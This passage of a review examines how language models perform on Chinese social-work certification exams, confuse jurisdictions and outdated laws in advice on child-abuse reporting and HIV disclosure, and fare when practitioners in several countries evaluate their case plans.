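According to the paper, some of these 135 answers were theoretically sound and followed international social work principles but did not match the approach that Chinese practice emphasises, which makes them mismatches in the sense used here. In others, the question may have been ambiguous or the answer key may have been wrong. Qi and colleagues did not count how many of the 135 were mismatches, so mismatches made up at most 10.5% of the 1,280 answers, if the reviewers judged correctly.

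That limit applies only to multiple-choice questions. Chinese examiners wrote all the options, so a model could recommend a service that does not exist in China only if an examiner had listed it. A model that writes its own plan for the carer has no such restriction, so its rate of mismatch could be much higher.

The share of wrong answers that had valid reasoning was almost the same for the Western models (76 of 231, or 32.9%) and the Chinese ones (59 of 196, or 30.1%). If Western training were the main cause of answers that are sound in theory but wrong for China, the Western share should have been much higher. Two Chinese models, Ernie and Moonshot, had the highest and lowest shares. On law questions alone, the Chinese models had the higher median, 42.1% against 33.2%. This evidence is weak because an unknown number of the 135 wrong answers with valid reasoning have nothing to do with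 foreign practice, but it does not support the idea that buying a Chinese model solves the problem in China.

### How far the reviewers agreed

The reviewers had to judge whether reasoning was valid, so how often they agreed matters. Qi and colleagues measure agreement with the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. With two categories, this is twice the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, minus one. Reviewers who always agree score 1, while reviewers who decide by coin toss agree half the time on average and score about 0.

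The more common version, Cohen's kappa, also subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it estimates chance from how often each reviewer uses each category. It can therefore be low despite high agreement when nearly every case falls in one category. Suppose two reviewers each accept 93% of the explanations for right answers. They would agree on 87% of them even if they assigned their verdicts at random at that rate (0.93² + 0.07²). If they actually agree on 92.5%, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.42. The adjusted statistic is 0.85, the figure Qi and colleagues report for right answers.

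The reported agreement score for wrong answers is 0.64, which means the reviewers agreed on 82% of them (2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64). At that rate, they would disagree on about 77 of all 427, more than half as many as the 135 classed as valid. Another group of reviewers could easily have counted noticeably more or fewer valid answers.

The choice of reviewers could also have affected the total. Bilingual social workers with master's-level training have probably read more international literature than many county agency staff, and may be more willing to accept an unfamiliar method as sound.

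### The group summary, the spotlight and the daughters

Qi and colleagues give several examples of the models' errors. In one question, a social worker sums up a group discussion by telling members that they have recognised their sources of strength, such as other people's trust, family love and the company of friends. Only Claude identified this as a professional summarising technique. The other seven models understood the sentence but did not recognise the technique.

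The paper treats this as a failure to recognise a skill specific to Chinese group work. That is debatable, since counsellors and group workers in Western countries also learn to summarise. The seven models that failed may have been poor at spotting a technique in dialogue. They included all four Chinese models, and the one model that did spot it was American.

Another question is about which qualities suit the leader of a community handicraft group. Of the eight models, only ChatGPT chose "loving putting self in the spotlight". Qi and colleagues think this answer reflects a Western outlook that clashes with Chinese disapproval of individual prominence. It may do so, and it fits the individualism that researchers have measured in some models' survey answers. But it is only one answer from one model, and the other three Western models did not give it. Many American social workers would not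 want such a leader either.

The inheritance questions are better evidence because Chinese law sets a clear standard by giving sons and daughters equal rights to inherit. Several models, both Chinese and Western, still favoured sons in their explanations. Qi and colleagues attribute this to social biases in the training text.

This bias resembles an older Chinese custom that the country's own law has rejected, not an American assumption. A social worker who worried only about Western bias might overlook it, or even mistake it for sensitivity to local culture. A model's advice could present it as natural that the carer does the nursing and her brothers get the flat. Qi and colleagues do not report how many explanations contained this bias.

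The models also misused or misinterpreted official language. Moonshot cited the "spirit of the document", a phrase from Party and government meetings, when answering a law question, where the phrase did not belong. Several models confused related professional terms and took "enterprises and public institutions", a standard administrative category, too literally.

The models also had trouble with *shegong*, a Chinese abbreviation that can mean social work, community work or "society work". Chinese institutions are still settling these terms. *Introducing 'society work'* (2025) discusses the country's new Society Work Department and argues that the separate term makes the international concept of social work clearer and helps to decolonise the profession in China. A model trained before such a change in terms will have learned the old usage.

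### The official key also contains imported ideas

One of the applied questions concerns Xiaomei, a middle-school pupil in her grandparents' care. Her parents have divorced, and her father is serving a sentence for fraud. She hears the neighbours gossip and avoids her classmates. The task is to choose the action that best reflects empowerment at the individual level, according to empowerment theory: removing the neighbours' prejudice, improving Xiaomei's ability to cope with discrimination, seeking community support for the family, or inviting her to a children's support group. Of these, only improving her ability to cope works on the individual.

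Empowerment theory came to China from the West, so a model trained only on American textbooks would be well prepared for this question, even without any information about Chinese schools or grandparents. This may be one reason the Western models did about as well as the Chinese ones on the applied paper. Testing this would require comparing scores on questions about imported theory with scores on questions about local practice, which Qi and colleagues did not do.

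Some Chinese practice is imported theory that teachers and officials have adopted, so the question is a fair test of what a Chinese candidate must know. But it is a poor test of cultural fit, because the theory it names determines the answer, although it is debatable whether Xiaomei needs coping skills more than her grandparents need help with the neighbours.

Another question shows what fixed options leave out. Zhou's client Li has stopped using drugs but has contracted HIV, and begs Zhou not to tell his wife. The wife complains to Zhou that her husband is distant, suspects an affair and hopes to save the marriage by getting pregnant. The options are to tell her directly, help Li with his distress, introduce him to a support group if he agrees, present his full details at an agency case meeting, or discuss with the wife how to keep the marriage going. A good supervisor would probably ask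 how Zhou could persuade Li to tell his wife himself, and how soon, but none of the options mentions this.

An official answer key is a convenient reference standard, but matching it does not prove that an answer is good practice. The American researchers had already disputed the key to their own country's examination. According to Qi and colleagues, social work in China follows government policy closely, so the key there may also reflect what officials want from social workers.

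Even for human candidates, it is uncertain how well the examination identifies competence. Li, Qin and Zhao ask whether those who pass have the professional competence their work requires. A model's pass is harder to interpret, because examiners can assume that a human candidate knows how to talk to a client.

### Sums, family trees and newer models

The models made elementary errors in arithmetic. One question concerns a person with a taxable income of 200,000 yuan who donates 60,000 yuan. The law allows a deduction of up to 30% of taxable income, which is 60,000 yuan in this case, so the whole donation is deductible. The models cited the law correctly but gave very different amounts. They also failed to work out how many counselling rooms a school needs under a rule they had quoted. In a question about an inheritance across several generations, none of the eight models worked out who should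 receive what.

Qi and colleagues explain that the models were predicting which numbers and phrases usually appear in such discussions instead of working through the problem. The design of the test probably made this worse. The prompt required the models to analyse each option but allowed only a fixed format, with the answer before the reason. Models of that generation write from left to right, so they had to choose an option before writing any of the calculation, and the explanation then justified a choice already made. This also affects the reviewers' results, because a valid explanation does not show that the model chose its answer for that reason.

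These failures occurred in models from 2024. While the study was under way, developers were already releasing models that reason in steps before answering, and current models handle such sums and family trees easily. Better reasoning would not necessarily correct the preference for sons, however, because a model can apply an inheritance rule correctly and still describe the daughter's claim as a disappointment to the family.

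A test from outside social work shows how quickly rankings change. Yang, Qin and colleagues, in *基于大语言模型的中国民航公务员考试测评*, gave five models questions from the 2022 to 2024 civil service examinations for China's aviation authority, which cover general knowledge, language, arithmetic, logic and data analysis. The scores were:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 145.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 145.20 |
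| ChatGPT-4o | 127.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 107.56 |
| Average human candidate | 93.50 |
| ERNIE Bot-4.0 Turbo | 86.40 |

DeepSeek's older model was the only one to fail a social work paper, but its successors came first here. Ernie had scored highest on the social work law paper, but here a version of it came last and was the only model to score below the human average. Ernie's success on the law paper therefore probably reflected knowledge of Chinese regulations more than general reasoning ability. The comparison is loose because the versions and examinations differ, but it is another reason not to choose a model by its country of origin.

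The main addition within social work is *Test Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Chinese Social Work Certification Examination* (October 2025). It gave the 2024 entry-level examination to ChatGPT 4.0 and ERNIE Bot, both now old systems, to test their knowledge and to check whether the examination is valid. The entry level has no separate law paper, which is the part of the intermediate examination on which the Chinese models did best.

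No one seems to have published a repeat of the eight-model comparison using 2026 models. It would not take much work, because Qi and colleagues have released their code and the full procedure. A repeat would need questions from a later year, since the 2023 exam and its answers may well be in newer models' training data. With little extra work, it could also test a version of the prompt that does not mention China and count the wrong answers that would have been right in another country.

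## Advice that follows the wrong country's law

Qi and colleagues named mainland China in their examination prompt, but a social worker may not name a country in her question. The model can then give her a rule that is accurate for a different country.

### How a foreign rule reaches a client

Suppose a social worker in a Berlin hospital trained abroad and prefers to write in English. A nine-year-old patient has belt marks on his legs and tells her that his father hit him. She asks a model what she has to do. It replies that she is a mandated reporter who must call child protective services at once and send a written report within 36 hours.

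All of this would be correct in California. The underlying principle, that a worker should not keep a suspicion of abuse to herself, is sound in Germany too. But German law imposes no general duty to report and no 36-hour deadline on her, and the responsible authority is the youth office. The law also expects her to discuss the situation with the boy and his parents first, unless that would endanger him. If she follows the reply, she may skip this step and pass on confidential information before the law allows it. Injuries like these might entitle her to call the youth office the same day anyway, but if her suspicion were vaguer, following the wrong rule could change what happens to the family.

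Such errors already occur in other fields. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites reports of Canadian accountants correcting AI tax guidance that was based on American rules, and of chatbots bringing foreign law into British employment disputes.

They also measured which country models assume when a question leaves it out. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed every hint of place. Four American and three Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek, answered them in English and in Chinese under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator then recorded whose rules each of the 2,520 answers relied on. Combining the results for all seven models gives these shares:

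| Instruction to the model | English prompts answered with US rules | Chinese prompts answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

When the prompt did not press for a single answer, most replies in English compared several countries or stayed general. A worker who demands one clear answer is therefore much more likely to get one based on US rules. The language of the question mattered more than the model's origin. The American models used US rules for fewer than 1% of the prompts in Chinese, so a social worker in San Francisco who writes in Chinese could receive mainland China's rules from an American product.

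The study recorded which country each answer assumed but did not check whether the rules were correct. Its prompts also gave less detail than a real case description, which may mention a currency or name an agency. These shares are therefore a poor estimate of how often social workers get advice based on foreign law.

### When the worker names the place

Naming the jurisdiction helps recent models a great deal. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts, covering 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. When a question named the jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max chose the right conclusion 97.8% to 100% of the time. When they had to match several conclusions to the right jurisdictions, their scores fell to between 40.5% (Gemini) and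 86.9% (Claude).

The high scores are probably inflated, because the researchers kept a question only if three other models agreed on the answer and its legal source. The low scores may understate the models' legal ability. GPT-5.6 matched all three jurisdictions correctly 43.7% of the time and each individual one only 47% to 51% of the time, so when it failed, it usually missed all three. Problems with the answer format could produce that pattern as easily as confusion about the law.

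The models were much worse at citing the law. Even when the jurisdiction was named, their citations scored only 46 to 61 out of 100 for matching the correct provisions. A worker who looks up the cited section may find that it does not support the model's conclusion, even when that conclusion is right.

An earlier study found large differences between places even though it named the city every time. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, turned 100 requests for legal advice on Reddit into short scenarios, 25 of them about family and custody. Three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had to answer each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, cite a provision and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual law:

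| Place | Inaccurate summaries, all topics | Seriously inaccurate, all topics | Inaccurate summaries, family law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 43% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 56% |

The models almost never invented a whole statute. Their errors were usually in the contents or section number of a real one, which a busy worker is less likely to notice. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the more often an answer came back in the same words, the fewer errors it contained. Their error rates cannot be compared directly with those in *CrossLex*, because their models were older and had to write a summary instead of picking an option.

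### Laws that change after training

A model can also name the right country but apply a law that is out of date or has not yet taken effect. *LexKairos* (2026), a test of how models handle legal dates, treats both errors as ways of arriving at the wrong legal basis.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested whether language models apply the right version of German statutes. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Such an objection had to be in writing and signed until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. On 115 questions about changes after November 2024, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time unaided, 47% with web search, and 83% when the system supplied the version in force on the relevant date. Many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those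 right. None of the model's 115 unaided answers received full marks for legal reasoning, and it never declined to answer. Another model scored the answers, and a legal expert who checked a sample largely agreed with the scores.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when events happened generally governs them, with some exceptions, so the newest version of a law is not always the right one. In the German study, web search did not help ChatGPT-5.2 with questions that called for an older version, as it got 50% right without search and 47% with it.

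Child protection law is changing quickly enough that a model's knowledge of it can be out of date. In England, statutory guidance on a new information duty came into force on 30 September 2026 (Powell, 2026, *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force*). A model whose training ended that summer cannot have learned from training that the guidance was in force.

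### Laws that differ within a country

In the United States, the law that applies often depends on the state. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about states' unemployment insurance laws. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food assistance from someone's unemployment benefit. Alabama may and Alaska may not, but Westlaw's AI tool answered yes for both. Westlaw's tool got 58% of all the questions right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%.

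STARA, which some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. The answer key came from federal government lawyers, who had missed some state provisions. Correcting it raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers rechecked only STARA's apparent errors, so the corrected score is not comparable with those of the commercial tools.

Accuracy also varies from state to state. In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), an earlier study of the same benefit laws, models working without retrieved statutes scored from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses or invents rules. In Australia, Curran and colleagues found errors in all of the models' summaries of New South Wales's tenancy act and in 39% of their summaries of the federal employment act. They suggest that smaller jurisdictions have less text online for models to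 learn from.

None of these studies used social workers' questions. The ones on family law and unemployment benefits come closest, because social workers help clients with both. The studies show that models confuse jurisdictions and versions of a law, and that their accuracy varies by place. They do not show how often a model would mislead a social worker about reporting abuse or client confidentiality. On those subjects, models' familiarity with American rules might make their advice better for American workers and worse for workers elsewhere, but this is an untested guess.

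### A suspicion of abuse in four jurisdictions

The case of the boy with the belt marks shows how far the rules differ. The Chinese provisions below date from 2016 and 2024, the German ones come from a 2021 reform, and the California ones are the 2025 versions. Workers who rely on them should check for later amendments.

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report |
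|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Organisations in close contact with children, and their staff | Actual or suspected harm, or other danger, that they discover at work | Police, civil affairs, education or other relevant departments |
| England (not yet in force) | Adults in regulated activity with children, and some other listed roles | Specified grounds to suspect a child sex offence | Police or local authority |
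| California | Listed professionals, including social workers | Knowledge or reasonable suspicion of abuse or neglect | Police, sheriff or county welfare department, or county probation where designated |
| Germany | No general duty | Serious signs of danger may permit a report | Youth office |

In mainland China, Article 11 of the Law on the Protection of Minors requires an immediate report. Article 14 of the Anti-Domestic Violence Law specifically requires social work agencies to report to the police, so the worker in this case should contact the police.

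California's rules are in sections 11164 to 11174.3 of its Penal Code. The worker must telephone immediately or as soon as practicable, and send the written report within 36 hours of learning of the incident. She must report if she knows of facts that would lead a reasonable person with her training to suspect abuse, even if she has no proof. Telling her supervisor does not fulfill her duty to report.

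Under section 4 of Germany's Act on Cooperation and Information in Child Protection, state-recognised social workers should normally discuss the danger with the child and the parents and encourage them to accept help. They are entitled to advice from a child protection specialist, to whom they can describe the case without names. They may inform the youth office if they consider its involvement necessary and talking has failed or would not avert the danger. They should tell the family beforehand unless that would put the child at risk. Agreements between youth welfare providers and the youth office, however, can oblige the providers' staff to inform it.

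England is the easiest of the four to get wrong in December 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April and contains a duty to report child sexual abuse. But Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026) reproduces a minister's answer that the duty will start at least 12 months after the Act became law. A model's advice to a worker could be wrong because it omits the Act or because it treats the duty as already in force.

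Even once it starts, the duty will not cover the boy, because it concerns only sexual offences. It will apply only if a worker has witnessed the offence, heard about it from the child or the offender in terms that would make a reasonable person suspect it, or seen an image that suggests it. Suspicion based only on a child's behaviour will not be enough, though it might be in California. The date of the offence does not matter. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), includes social workers among the people in regulated activity and explains that one report per incident is enough.

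An English worker cannot ignore the belt marks just because she has no duty to report them. Family Law's *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse in England moves forward* (2026) notes that statutory guidance already expects anyone worried about a child's welfare to consider a referral. If the worker is employed by the local authority's children's service, her own employer receives these referrals. Under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, the authority must make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect significant harm.

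Hong Kong has its own law, so naming China would not be precise enough there. The social worker He, who hesitated to report the father with the feather duster, worked in Hong Kong. Since 20 January 2026, its Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse Ordinance has required social workers to report reasonable suspicions that a child has suffered serious harm or is at real risk of it. The ordinance would oblige him to report the father only if the beating met that threshold. A model that applied the mainland's law would give him a lower threshold, and one trained on older text might give him the outdated answer that no such duty existed.

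### The client who wants his HIV status kept from his wife

In the Chinese examination, Zhou's client Li has HIV and begs Zhou not to tell Li's wife, who hopes to become pregnant. Article 38 of China's national Regulations on AIDS Prevention and Treatment, as amended in 2019, requires Li to inform his sexual partners promptly and to take measures to protect others from infection. Article 39 forbids any organisation or individual to disclose, without Li's consent, information that could identify him as infected. The regulations give Zhou no express power to tell the wife.

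The Chinese verb in Article 39 can also mean "make public", so lawyers could argue about whether it covers telling a spouse in private. But the Personal Information Protection Law treats health information as sensitive and generally requires separate consent before anyone handles it, so Zhou has another reason to keep silent.

Provincial law can change the answer. In Yunnan, rules in force since March 2021 allow medical institutions to tell a spouse if the infected person does not. A social worker there would have to work with the hospital, which holds this power. The national AIDS regulations may change, because they operate under the Infectious Diseases Law, and a rewritten version of that law took effect on 1 September 2025.

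In California, Li's doctor may tell the wife, but does not have to. Section 121015 of the Health and Safety Code allows a physician to inform a spouse of a confirmed positive HIV test after counselling the patient and seeking his consent to notify her. The physician must not identify the patient, although a wife could often guess who it is. The section does not give social workers this power, and section 120980 penalises disclosing someone's HIV test result without written authorisation, with some exceptions.

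A model might still tell Zhou that he has a "duty to warn", a phrase familiar to American therapists. Section 43.92 of California's Civil Code concerns a therapist's duty to protect people when a patient communicates a serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable victim. It covers licensed clinical social workers, but Li has made no threat and the section does not mention infection. The advice would therefore be doubtful in California and have no basis in China's AIDS regulations.

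### Where the law leaves room for judgement

If a model gives the Berlin worker a 36-hour deadline, a colleague can check the German statute and show that it contains none, even if the two disagree about family life or good social work. An answer that contradicts the statute is wrong even when the professional reasoning behind it is sound. For example, advice that a beneficiary may witness a Chinese will would be wrong even if the explanation was very sensitive to the family.

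The law settles much less about how to work with Li. It requires Li to inform his wife, but it does not determine how many conversations Zhou should allow before involving a doctor, or whether Li would find it easier to tell her with Zhou in the room. Experienced workers could disagree about both, and a reviewer who marked one approach as an error would be enforcing a preference. Similarly, the law determines whether the exhausted carer's worker may telephone the brothers without her consent, but choosing between setting limits and holding a family meeting is usually a question of method.

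Some rules combine law and judgement. "Reasonable suspicion" and "serious harm" are legal terms, but a worker has to judge whether a particular bruise or a child's silence meets them. Countries also differ in what they leave to judgement. In California, the worker who reports the belt marks decides for herself whether to speak to the parents first. In Germany, the statute makes that conversation the normal first step, so a model that leaves it out makes a legal error.

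## What practitioners found when they tried the advice

Where the law leaves the choice of method open, someone who knows the work has to judge whether a plan suits the client. Researchers in Southeast Asia, Canada and the United States have asked practitioners to do this, or something close to it. Their studies are small and mostly record opinions, but they are closer to everyday casework than the examination and the legal tests are.

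### A tool with three methods on its menu

For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan and colleagues (2025) worked with practitioners in an unnamed Southeast Asian country. In November 2023 they held two workshops with 27 practitioners on how AI might help with casework. In May 2024 they ran eight focus groups in which 24 practitioners from a family service agency tried a prototype on anonymised case files. The prototype ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now old.

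The tool could draft a plan using one of three intervention models: cognitive behavioural therapy, task-centred work or solution-focused brief therapy. In solution-focused brief therapy, the worker asks the client to describe life without the problem, looks for times when the problem was weaker and builds on what helped then.

All three are Western-style frameworks. For the exhausted carer, cognitive behavioural therapy might examine her belief that a good daughter never asks for help. A solution-focused plan might start from the last week in which she slept well. A task-centred plan might have her ring one brother by Friday about covering Saturday nights. Each plan starts with the daughter rather than with a meeting of the whole family. A worker could bring the brothers into a task-centred plan, but nothing on the menu prompts her to. Because the menu limits the model to these three kinds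 of plan, it would narrow the advice even if the model had no cultural lean.

The menu may still have suited its users, since social workers in many Asian countries learn these methods and practitioners took part in the design. Fixing the method in advance also prevents a model from piling up theories that do not match its plans. *Enhancing Case Formulation Competence in Novice Counselors* (Dai, Han and Xu, 2026), a study in China, had GPT-4o analyse counselling cases without telling it which theory its plans should follow. Experienced counsellors who rated the results complained of this fault.

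### Useful ideas and plans that did not fit

The practitioners in Southeast Asia thought the tool could give new workers ideas they would not have had alone. They also saw a use for it in supervision, the regular meetings in which an experienced colleague reviews a worker's cases, because a draft plan raises questions to discuss. Even a bad draft could help, since a supervisor might ask a new worker why the plan would fail with a particular client and learn from the answer how well she understands both the method and the client.

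Some of the advice had important flaws. One plan left out a risk of violence. Another recommended a family workshop for a client who was reluctant to accept outside help. A third proposed cognitive behavioural therapy for a client who lacked the abilities it requires. The model also lacked information about the parenting workshops available locally.

Most of these examples have simpler explanations than a Western model misunderstanding Asian families. A risk of violence belongs in a safety plan in any country. The model either overlooked violence mentioned in the case file or lacked a fact that the practitioners supplied. In cognitive behavioural therapy, clients have to observe their own thoughts, put them into words and usually practise between meetings, so someone who cannot do this would struggle with it in a Western country too.

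The missing parenting workshops reflect a gap in knowledge of local services more than of culture. A worker needs to know which courses run in her district, whether they have places and who may attend. A model could give advice that suits a country's family life and still recommend a course that has closed.

Only the family workshop might be a cultural mismatch. In some communities, people are ashamed to discuss family trouble in front of strangers, and a plan that presents a group workshop as an easy first step doesn't account for this. But a client may also refuse outside help because an earlier social worker let her down, or because she works nights. One test is whether the plan would suit most other clients in the same district. The mismatch is probably cultural if the plan would put most of them off, but if it would suit them, the model's advice doesn't account for something about this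 client.

Tan and colleagues thought that many of the flaws came from missing local knowledge. That is fairly encouraging, because an agency can supply a list of courses or a fuller description of the client much more easily than it can change a model's assumptions about families. However, their focus groups produced only examples, which cannot show how often each kind of flaw occurs. Practitioners may also spot a missing course more easily than an assumption about independence that they absorbed in their own training.

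### Following a family's case in Canada

In the Canadian child welfare study, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon and colleagues asked a model to recognise from a case note whether the family or its worker was making progress. This is a more modest task than giving advice, but advice on the next step depends on it. The agency they worked with wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. Each family's service plan lists activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger, and workers write notes on their calls, visits and other contacts.

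The researchers picked 100 cases, 25 from each of four bands of duration. They had Llama 3.1 summarise each note and then answer yes or no to whether it showed work on a given activity. They used a small version of the model, with 8 billion parameters, because it could run on local computers without sending families' records elsewhere. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes and asked two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones. The model and the human reader agreed less in longer cases:

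| Length of case | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% |

The published rates imply that about 21% of the notes the model marked as relevant were irrelevant in the shortest cases, and about 35% in the longest. Moon and colleagues point out that workers would want the most help with complex cases, where the model did worse.

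Some of the errors came from local language. One note recorded that a hospital, identified only by an acronym, had put a mother "on a Form 1". Doctors in Ontario can use this form to have someone held for a psychiatric assessment. A local worker would see at once that the note was relevant to the mother's mental health plan, but the model missed it. The model also interpreted professional terms too loosely. A "safety plan" means something specific in child welfare, but the model counted notes that mentioned safety in general.

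Other errors came from missing facts. The researchers had replaced names with labels to protect people's privacy, so when an activity required one parent to do something, the model gave credit if anyone did it. The human reader could usually tell from pronouns and context which parent a note meant. Families' circumstances also changed faster than their plans. A parent whose task was to spend time with a child might be under house arrest and unable to visit, and the notes would then describe problems the plan didn't mention.

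A larger model from 2026 would probably recognise Form 1 and might make better use of the pronouns. Some other notes would be as hard for it as they were for the staff. In one case, the service plan told the agency to get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents fought so much that the caseworker arranged the children's visits between them herself, unwillingly and outside her main duties. The agency's researchers said that a manager might see no progress on the plan, because no mediator was involved, but that it could also count as progress, because caseworkers often do such things to build a relationship with a family. The model had to answer yes or no, so its answer could not show this disagreement, which a supervisor would want to hear about.

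The study covered one agency and one small model, and it did not test advice on interventions. But it shows that a model can get local practice wrong even in an English-speaking Western country, on routine paperwork such as a hospital form.

### Medical language in peer support

Peer specialists support people with mental illness or addiction and have lived with such conditions themselves. They help people find housing, food and benefits, as social workers do, but they do not act as clinicians. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (February 2026), Peng and colleagues asked 16 peer specialists and 10 service users at an organisation in New Jersey what they thought of an LLM that would recommend activities, services and benefits. The tool did not exist yet. In nine online workshops and two interviews, the participants reacted to comic strips that showed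 how it might work.

They saw some advantages. The organisation works with eight dimensions of wellness, including money, work, housing and health, and few people know the services in all of them. An LLM could gather information about these services, put official language into plain words and help someone practise for a job interview. One service user preferred the idea of a short, relevant list to the long list of results from a Google search.

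The peer specialists objected mainly to the vocabulary. They had noticed that models tend to write of patients, treatment and compliance, whereas peer specialists speak of service users, choice and a recovery journey. The difference affects who makes the decisions, because calling a refusal noncompliance treats it as a failure to follow a professional's prescription rather than as the person's own choice. One peer specialist suggested a firm rule against the tool using the word "patient". That rule would be easy to add, but a model could follow it and still build every plan around a diagnosis. Another worried that the tool would treat a wrong diagnosis as the most important fact about a person and look for services on that basis.

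The participants also expected models to give advice that their service users could not follow. A model might recommend a service in the next town when no bus goes there, or suggest something that requires a phone to someone who doesn't have one. "Get eight hours of sleep" is poor advice for someone who does not know where she will spend the night. One peer specialist said that LLMs "just focus on the middle class". Participants also feared that a model might recommend calling the police in a crisis, although in some communities a police visit puts the person in more danger.

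This is a mismatch between professional cultures within one country. An American model trained mostly on American text could still give these New Jersey workers advice based on a medical framework they reject. Adapting a model to national averages would not help them, because clinical language may well be the national norm.

Most of these complaints are predictions. Ten of the 16 peer specialists said that they did not often use generative AI in their work, and none of the service users had ever used it in peer support. But a few participants described problems they had already had. One had asked an LLM for a housing authority's contact details and received two wrong web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist and a dead phone number. Another had found an LLM's examples for people in supported housing unusable, but got better suggestions after explaining that these people were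 cynical, burnt out and unlikely to trust anything. In that case, at least, the first answer was poor partly because the prompt had too little detail.

### American clinicians who want ideas but keep the decisions

For *Clinical Social Workers’ Perceptions of Large Language Models in Practice* (2026), Báez, Ahn and colleagues interviewed 21 clinical social workers after each had worked through a case consultation exercise with ChatGPT and watched a video of a client using it. Many found ChatGPT useful for paperwork and for generating ideas. They were concerned about confidentiality, the quality of the information, lost nuance, and the model's limited empathy and understanding of context.

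These practitioners questioned even high-quality output if using it seemed to weaken the relationship with the client or put the client at risk, according to Fordham Graduate School of Social Service, where one of the researchers teaches. They were most comfortable using the tool for brainstorming, documentation and supervision, where a person still made the important decisions. The 24 practitioners in Southeast Asia worked in a different country and with a different tool, but they also valued it for ideas and supervision. Agreement between two small groups is weak evidence, but it suggests that where workers think a model belongs in their job depends on more than whether its advice fits their country.

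*Social Work Opportunities and Challenges with Generative AI* (Baez, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same 21 interviews, describes a turning point when participants spoke of their fear that AI could reduce the need for human social workers. That fear gives them a reason to judge a model's advice harshly, though their criticism may still be right, and they were willing to use the model for ideas. Researchers who want to know how good the advice is should therefore have practitioners rate plans without knowing who or what wrote them.

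### How a poor plan gets past a worker

All these practitioners were looking for faults because researchers had asked them to. In everyday work, a social worker wants a plan, and several things make it easier to accept a poor one.

When a language model writes a plan that recommends a non-existent parenting course, the plan is as grammatical and confidently worded as one that recommends a real course. The peer specialists worried that this tone would lead service users to trust the model over them, or push the specialists to defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review from October 2026, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept automated recommendations, but found no study that had tested this directly.

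People can over-trust a machine's advice even when it contains no eloquent prose. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

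In the radiology experiment, inexperienced readers were much easier to mislead than experienced ones, but experienced readers were still misled to some extent. A social work supervisor who reads a model's plan before hearing what the worker thinks may be misled too. However, radiology differs from social work in many ways, and the experiment used fake suggestions instead of a working product.

The Chinese counselling study shows how inexperience can hide weak advice, although only five novices took part. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o in July 2024 to write case formulations, which explain why a client has a problem, why it began when it did, what keeps it going and what protects the client. Experienced counsellors, whom the paper calls supervisors, and the novices rated the model's work from 1 to 5, where 3 meant adequate:

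| Quality rated | Supervisors' average | Novices' average |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3.25 | 4.2 |
| Coherence | 3.42 | 4.2 |
| Complexity | 2.92 | 4.2 |
| Specificity | 3.00 | 3.8 |

The novices thought the formulations were good, while the supervisors found them barely adequate. The gap was widest for complexity, meaning how well a formulation distinguishes and connects the different sides of a person's life. The two groups rated partly different texts. The supervisors saw the best of every three outputs for two published Western cases, and one novice rated output about his or her own client. The supervisors also disagreed a good deal with one another about complexity and specificity. Still, novices have little reason to correct a formulation if they cannot see that it would fit many other clients equally well.

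The novices first wrote their own formulations and then revised them with the model's help. On average the revised versions were more comprehensive and coherent, but not significantly more complex or specific. How the novices used the model seemed to matter. The one who compared the model's analysis with the first draft and filled the gaps did best. Two others adopted the model's output directly. One worked from outputs that the researchers had selected, and improved. The other, who operated ChatGPT alone, stopped after a single exchange and produced a worse formulation than before. This counsellor apparently gave the tool the highest rating for usefulness.

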